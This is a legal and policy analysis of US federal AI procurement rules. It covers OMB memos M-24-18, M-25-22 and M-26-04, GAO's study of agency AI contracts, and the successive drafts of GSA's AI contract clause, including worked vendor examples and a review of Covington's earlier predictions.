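| Biometric AI | Separate terms | No separate terms; OMB promises a playbook |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours or in a timely manner | No reporting term |
| American-made AI | No stated preference | General policy without a definition |

### Does M-25-22 favor commercial buying?

Covington inferred that agencies following M-25-22 are expected, as far as the law allows, to use commercial-item contracting, the FAR's streamlined way of buying things already sold on the open market. The firm based this on the memo's support for market research and performance-based techniques, and on its language about efficiency, innovation and competition.

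The memo is weak evidence for that. It never tells agencies to use commercial-item procedures, and M-24-18 promoted market research and performance-based techniques in very similar words. Some of the new terms also fit poorly with buying a standard product, because a company that sells the same subscription to everyone may not want to negotiate hidden tests and model portability with one customer.

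Covington's inference still predicted the direction of policy correctly, though the push to buy commercial products and services came mainly from outside the memo. Later in April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy them as far as practicable, and the FAR Council then changed the FAR to generally require this when possible, as GAO describes.

### An example: a chatbot for a whole department

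A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot to every bureau of a department can't rely on the exception for common commercial products, because AI is the chatbot's main function.

If the department had issued its solicitation in the eleven days when M-24-18's general terms applied, the company would have had to hand over:

- an account of how it trained and evaluated the model, including relevant information on data, computing power and design
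- the results of its testing and red-teaming, and what it did about any problems
- documentation of the controls that limit harmful or illegal output

It would also have had to accept terms requiring it to:

- make realistic audio, images and video identifiable as AI-generated
- use best practices to prevent harmful output, and make best efforts to remove known child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images from its training data
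- respect the division of intellectual property and, where relevant and practicable, the terms on lock-in and pricing

The department could have asked for training logs and figures on energy use as well.

Under M-25-22, the company should expect to hand over a description of its own testing procedures and enough access for the department to run tests. If the department allows the company to do the testing instead, it must ask for detailed results. The company should also expect to accept:

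- a ban on training its commercial models with the department's non-public data unless the department consents
- tests on data that it can't see
- terms on portability, licensing and pricing
- privacy terms if the chatbot will handle personal information

The standard terms in M-25-22 are shorter than those in M-24-18, and most of them concern the department's interests as a customer. They no longer require vendors to explain how the model was trained or to filter its training data, though OMB later added separate terms for language models in M-26-04.

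The answer could depend on how employees will use the chatbot. If the department can foresee that staff will use its output as a principal basis for benefit decisions, that use is probably high-impact, and the company must supply what the department needs for its impact assessment. This is hard to determine for a general-purpose product before anyone has used it, so it would be wise for a vendor to ask during the bidding.

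### How agencies buy AI in practice

GAO offers the best evidence on what happens when agencies negotiate these contracts. It studied 13 AI purchases at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. It reviewed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed officials at those four agencies and the Commerce Department. Because GAO chose the purchases for variety, its findings can't be used to estimate how common a problem is across the government. The contracts also all predate M-25-22, so they provide no evidence on whether its terms work.

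Officials at all five agencies described trouble with finding technical experts, securing rights to data and intellectual property, slow procurement, defining requirements, testing, and predicting costs. GAO found that M-25-22 addresses all six areas. This shows that OMB picked relevant subjects, but it doesn't show that agencies can get the terms they need.

Two cases from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) show the problems that missing contract terms can cause. FEMA didn't obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract for a system that assesses disaster damage from aerial images, so it couldn't share the model's output with other federal and state partners. For a second system, which helps write plans to reduce disaster risks, FEMA used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. That contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, and officials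 couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award. FEMA has since retired both systems.

The second case also shows that the push toward commercial products and existing contracts has a drawback, because an agency that buys on terms written for other software may get few of the protections in M-25-22. These routes are faster, though, which matters when a contract under the FAR can take two years to award, as senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO.

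Vendors sometimes add AI that an agency didn't ask for. GSA, for example, bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot. M-24-18 advised agencies to require notice before a vendor adds AI features, but M-25-22 only advises them to consider requiring it, where relevant. The GSA case suggests that the older wording was better, since an agency can't test a feature it doesn't know about.

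AI can also cost more than agencies expect. The Army rejected proposals for AI targeting software on its XM-30 combat vehicles because the license fees were around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. GSA chose to pay by use for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies, because it expected most employees to use the platform only lightly. Both memos call for pricing transparency, which would help agencies compare such offers.

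Under M-25-22, agencies are expected to share what they learn, including contract language, through an online repository run by GSA. GAO studied purchases at four agencies and found that none systematically collected such lessons. Veterans Affairs, for instance, retired a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses because it didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. Officials kept no record of the lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

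GAO recommended that all four agencies require their staff to collect lessons and submit them to the repository. The agencies agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026, but that month GAO still listed every recommendation as open. Agency officials also told GAO that they had to work out how to buy AI on their own and wanted vetted contract terms they could reuse.

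## GSA's purchasing role and its AI contract clause

Agencies that write their own AI contracts can interpret M-25-22 differently. GSA can reduce that variation because other agencies buy through its contracts. The Trump administration has tried to give GSA a larger share of federal purchasing. In March 2025, the president ordered agencies to consolidate their buying of common goods and services in GSA. Covington noted that the order covers domestic procurement and applies only as far as the law permits. M-25-22 then made GSA responsible for writing AI buying guides and running the shared repository. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a GSA "AI procurement toolbox" that would let any agency choose among several models.

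In August 2025, GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), its standing catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. It also negotiated government-wide deals for them under a program called OneGov. FedScoop reported in 2026 that millions of federal employees had been using the three chatbots under those deals, which were about to expire.

GSA changes the terms for every Schedule contractor at once through a "refresh". Covington covered Refresh 30, planned for November 2025, which gave companies ten business days to comment and no more than 90 days to accept. According to GSA's *Significant Changes Attachment for MAS Refresh 30* (2025), the refresh would align the Schedule with the rewritten FAR. Covington thought GSA wanted to gain experience with the new clauses on the Schedule first. In March 2026, GSA tried to introduce its AI clause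 through a refresh too.

We found no detailed Covington analysis of the clause's terms, its drafts or the OMB memo behind it. GSA's documents and other law firms' alerts are better sources on all three.

### M-26-04 and "unbiased" language models

OMB issued M-26-04 on December 11, 2025 to carry out the executive order on ideologically neutral AI, which Covington's lawyers had discussed in their Briefing Paper. The memo applies to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sets two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers.

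Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their buying procedures. They must obtain at least the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Most of this evidence comes from the vendor, which also chooses which of its tests to describe. To check independently, an agency needs a contract term that lets it run its own tests, and GSA's clause includes one.

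The memo also increases the legal risk for vendors that make a mistake. The law firm Baker Botts points to the memo's statement that compliance is "material to contract eligibility and payment". A false claim violates the False Claims Act only if the falsehood is material, which depends largely on whether the government would have refused to pay if it had known the truth. Baker Botts thinks OMB chose the phrase to make materiality easier to prove. But the firm's footnotes cite a Supreme Court ruling that calling a requirement material isn't enough to make it so, and a case in which a breach was immaterial because the government knew of it and kept buying. Covington's 2025 warning about False Claims Act investigations looks justified, though it is far from certain that a vendor would lose such a case over a biased chatbot.

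### The March 2026 draft

GSA released the first draft of its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on March 6, five days before M-26-04's deadline. It planned to add the clause to all new and existing Schedule contracts through Refresh 31, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

GSA's draft turned several of M-25-22's preferences into requirements. It replaced the memo's policy of buying American with a ban on foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity made, developed or controlled. The draft defined American AI only as systems "developed and produced in the United States". Baker Botts doubted that anyone could apply this definition, and gave the example of a typical system with an American developer, training data labeled in Kenya, open-source parts from several countries and chips made in Taiwan.

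The draft also went beyond M-25-22's ban on training commercial models with non-public agency data. It barred contractors from using any government data to improve any model, or to inform their own sales and strategy. It defined government data as everything an agency put into the system and everything the system produced, including most logs. The government would also own "custom developments," including configurations and workflows made for an agency, while the vendor would keep its underlying model.

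GSA intended the clause to cover contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", but the draft would also require contractors to disclose all AI they used in performing a contract and make them responsible for any company that supplied it. Baker Botts warned that merely using a coding assistant could subject a contractor to these terms.

Another term gave the government a license to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause barred the system from refusing requests based on the vendor's "discretionary policies" and overrode conflicting terms of service. Baker Botts concluded that vendors would have to remove safety restrictions, even ones that EU law requires. That probably overstates the effect, since a safeguard required by statute is hardly discretionary, and GSA did not ask vendors to retrain their models. The term would still have applied to many filters and usage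 rules that vendors add around a model. Baker Botts argues more convincingly that a vendor might violate the clause's own requirement of truthful answers if it removed refusals, because some models refuse questions that they can't answer reliably.

### Anthropic and the lawful-purpose term

The Defense Department had just made a similar demand of Anthropic. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and held that the law, not a supplier's policies, should limit military use. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such surveillance threatened civil liberties and that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

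The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company before, and the government removed Anthropic from the Schedule. GSA published its draft clause the same week. Baker Botts sees the clause as extending the Pentagon's demand to every AI vendor, and the timing and wording support that reading, although GSA gave no such reason in the draft.

Anthropic sued on March 9, and the court scheduled a preliminary injunction hearing for March 24. The case's current status is unclear. The dispute matters less to other GSA vendors than it did in March because GSA dropped the lawful-purpose term from its next draft.

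### The June revision

Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) recount in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that companies objected to the draft's scope, its ban on foreign components, its license and the informal way GSA had issued the draft. GSA extended the comment period from March 20 to April 3 and postponed the clause. Federal Schedules' *GSA MAS Refresh 32* (2026) reports that GSA also left the clause out of Refresh 32 on June 4.

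On June 17, GSA published a heavily revised version of the clause for comment until August 3. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) left open whether a deviation or a formal rulemaking would follow. Baker Botts had suggested that the first draft's 14-day comment period might be open to a legal challenge. A federal statute generally prevents significant procurement policies from taking effect until 60 days after publication for comment. The June notice weakened that argument because the clause took effect four months later.

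The June version applied only when an LLM processed government data. It exempted common commercial products such as word processors, as M-25-22 does, and also LLMs that were incidental to the contract. But it covered all GSA contracts, not just the Schedule. GSA limited the license to the purposes of each contract or order. It asked contractors to "maximize the use of" American models but did not ban all others. Contractors would keep their "background data", such as reference materials they already owned. Crowell & Moring lists further concessions, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix a problem before the government terminates a contract for cause.

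The revision was stricter about bias. In March, GSA had asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles, but the revision required them to "ensure" that their systems complied. No developer can promise that every answer a model gives will comply, so this was probably the least realistic duty in either draft.

GSA also replaced the contractor's general responsibility for its AI providers with separate flow-down clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that these clauses could reach companies that weren't parties to the main contract. Pullin and colleagues added that such a company might not know it was supporting federal work.

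Trade groups and technology companies welcomed parts of the revision but wanted more changes. The Professional Services Council (PSC), an association of government contractors, approved of the narrower license and the new approach to foreign ownership. But in its comments, PSC (2026) called the flow-down terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and asked GSA to phase the clause in. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections, including to the bias terms and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

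### The clause as issued

GSA issued the final text of the clause as a deviation at the end of September 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and could also add it to existing contracts, and that it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. A formal rulemaking is to follow, but GSA has given no dates. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule through Refresh 34 on November 6.

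The table compares the three versions, based on GSA's text for March, the analysis by Pullin and colleagues for June, and the accounts by Will and Wiley for the final clause.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that contractors supply or use in performing a contract | LLMs that process government data, with two exceptions | LLM products the government buys; contractors' internal use generally excluded |
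| License | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes of the contract or order | No reported return to the March wording |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Maximize use of American models | Origin and control terms remain, with no flow-down for fully open models |
| Data and custom work | Government owns both | Same, but contractors keep background data | Wider definition of background data |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for all AI providers | Separate clauses for four roles | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
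| Bias | Commercial efforts to follow the principles | Ensure compliance | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Notice of harmful model changes | Seven days | Seven days, or as soon as practicable in some cases | Seven days |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Cap set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The change to flow-down follows an argument from Nvidia that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who wrote the model. A developer that only publishes a model for others to download now probably falls outside the flow-down terms. The exception to the foreign-control terms is narrower, covering open-source components and "fully open" models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. Open-weight models don't qualify, and the developers of many models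 called open source publish little more than the weights.

The final scope is wider than June's in one respect, because GSA expressly included document and productivity tools in which an LLM is a material feature. A popular office program might therefore fall outside M-25-22's terms but still be subject to the clause.

GSA also added a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is planning. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test at a listening session in July. The definition closes a gap, because a log can reveal an agency's plans without containing any documents.

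*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collected reactions to the final text. Tillipman welcomed the removal of most references to the unbiased AI principles, which she considered technically and contractually unworkable. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought several parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

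Two civil liberties groups had the narrower concern that the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation found that phrase unclear. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could use the remaining language to pressure a vendor, though less easily than under the drafts.

Suppliers have reason to share that concern. The June draft let an agency suspend a model until the vendor fixed the model's performance problems, while the final clause lets the government suspend it "at any time". A vendor could lose its revenue from an order without knowing what to correct.

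### An example: a document tool built on another firm's model

Suppose a small company sells the Department of Veterans Affairs a tool that summarizes documents by sending each one to a large developer's LLM. Baker Botts used a similar case to criticize the March draft, because a small company often depends on a standard online agreement that the developer won't negotiate.

The issued clause covers the tool because the LLM is a material feature and government documents pass through it. The developer is probably a subcontractor under the clause because it operates the model and handles those documents. The company therefore has to pass the clause down to the developer, use best efforts to vet the developer, and keep evidence such as a signed attestation. If the developer refuses, the company probably needs another model or a government version of the service with suitable terms.

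The company could instead run a downloaded model on its own servers. The developer would then never see the department's data, so it probably wouldn't be subject to the flow-down terms. But the company would have to check who made the model and who controls it, especially if the developer had published only the weights.

The company keeps the templates and reference materials it had before the contract. If GSA kept the June terms on custom work, the department would own a workflow built specially for its claims forms. Processing times in the company's logs are harmless, but a sudden rise in questions about one hospital could reveal an unannounced plan to close it. The company shouldn't use that information to decide what to sell the department next.

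If the developer replaces its model and the summaries become materially less accurate, the company has seven days to notify the department. The company may not know about the change unless the developer warns it or it runs its own tests. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that GSA's clause combines notice with access to the successor model and testing by the buyer, and recommends the same structure for private contracts. The company would be wise to ask its developer for those rights before promising them to the department.

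The company must also report any material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. If the department terminates a $400,000 order for cause, the company could owe up to $100,000 in decommissioning costs. That cap wouldn't limit damages under the False Claims Act, which can reach three times the government's loss. Although the final clause reduces the problem, small companies therefore still carry much of the risk for a model they don't control.

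### Covington's expectations

Covington's 2024 advice to prepare for intellectual property disputes, document requests and closer scrutiny has held up well, because the clause covers all three. But vendors may have less room to bargain than Covington expected, because GSA wrote one standard clause. The March draft let an agency and a contractor agree to change the data and intellectual property terms for a single order, but the June draft required the contracting officer to authorize any adjustment in writing.

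The firm was partly right to warn that incident-reporting rules would vary by agency. Both GSA drafts set a 72-hour deadline for security incidents, and the issued clause sets one for material violations. A common clause makes variation less likely among agencies that buy through GSA, but not among those that write their own contracts.

Covington was right in 2025 to draw attention to American-made AI and to limits on training with agency data, since both became contract terms. The Briefing Paper also gave sound advice to prepare for changes to existing contracts. GSA's clause fits less well with Covington's view that M-25-22 pointed agencies toward commercial-item contracting. Commercial buyers normally accept much of a seller's standard agreement, but the clause overrides any part that conflicts with it.
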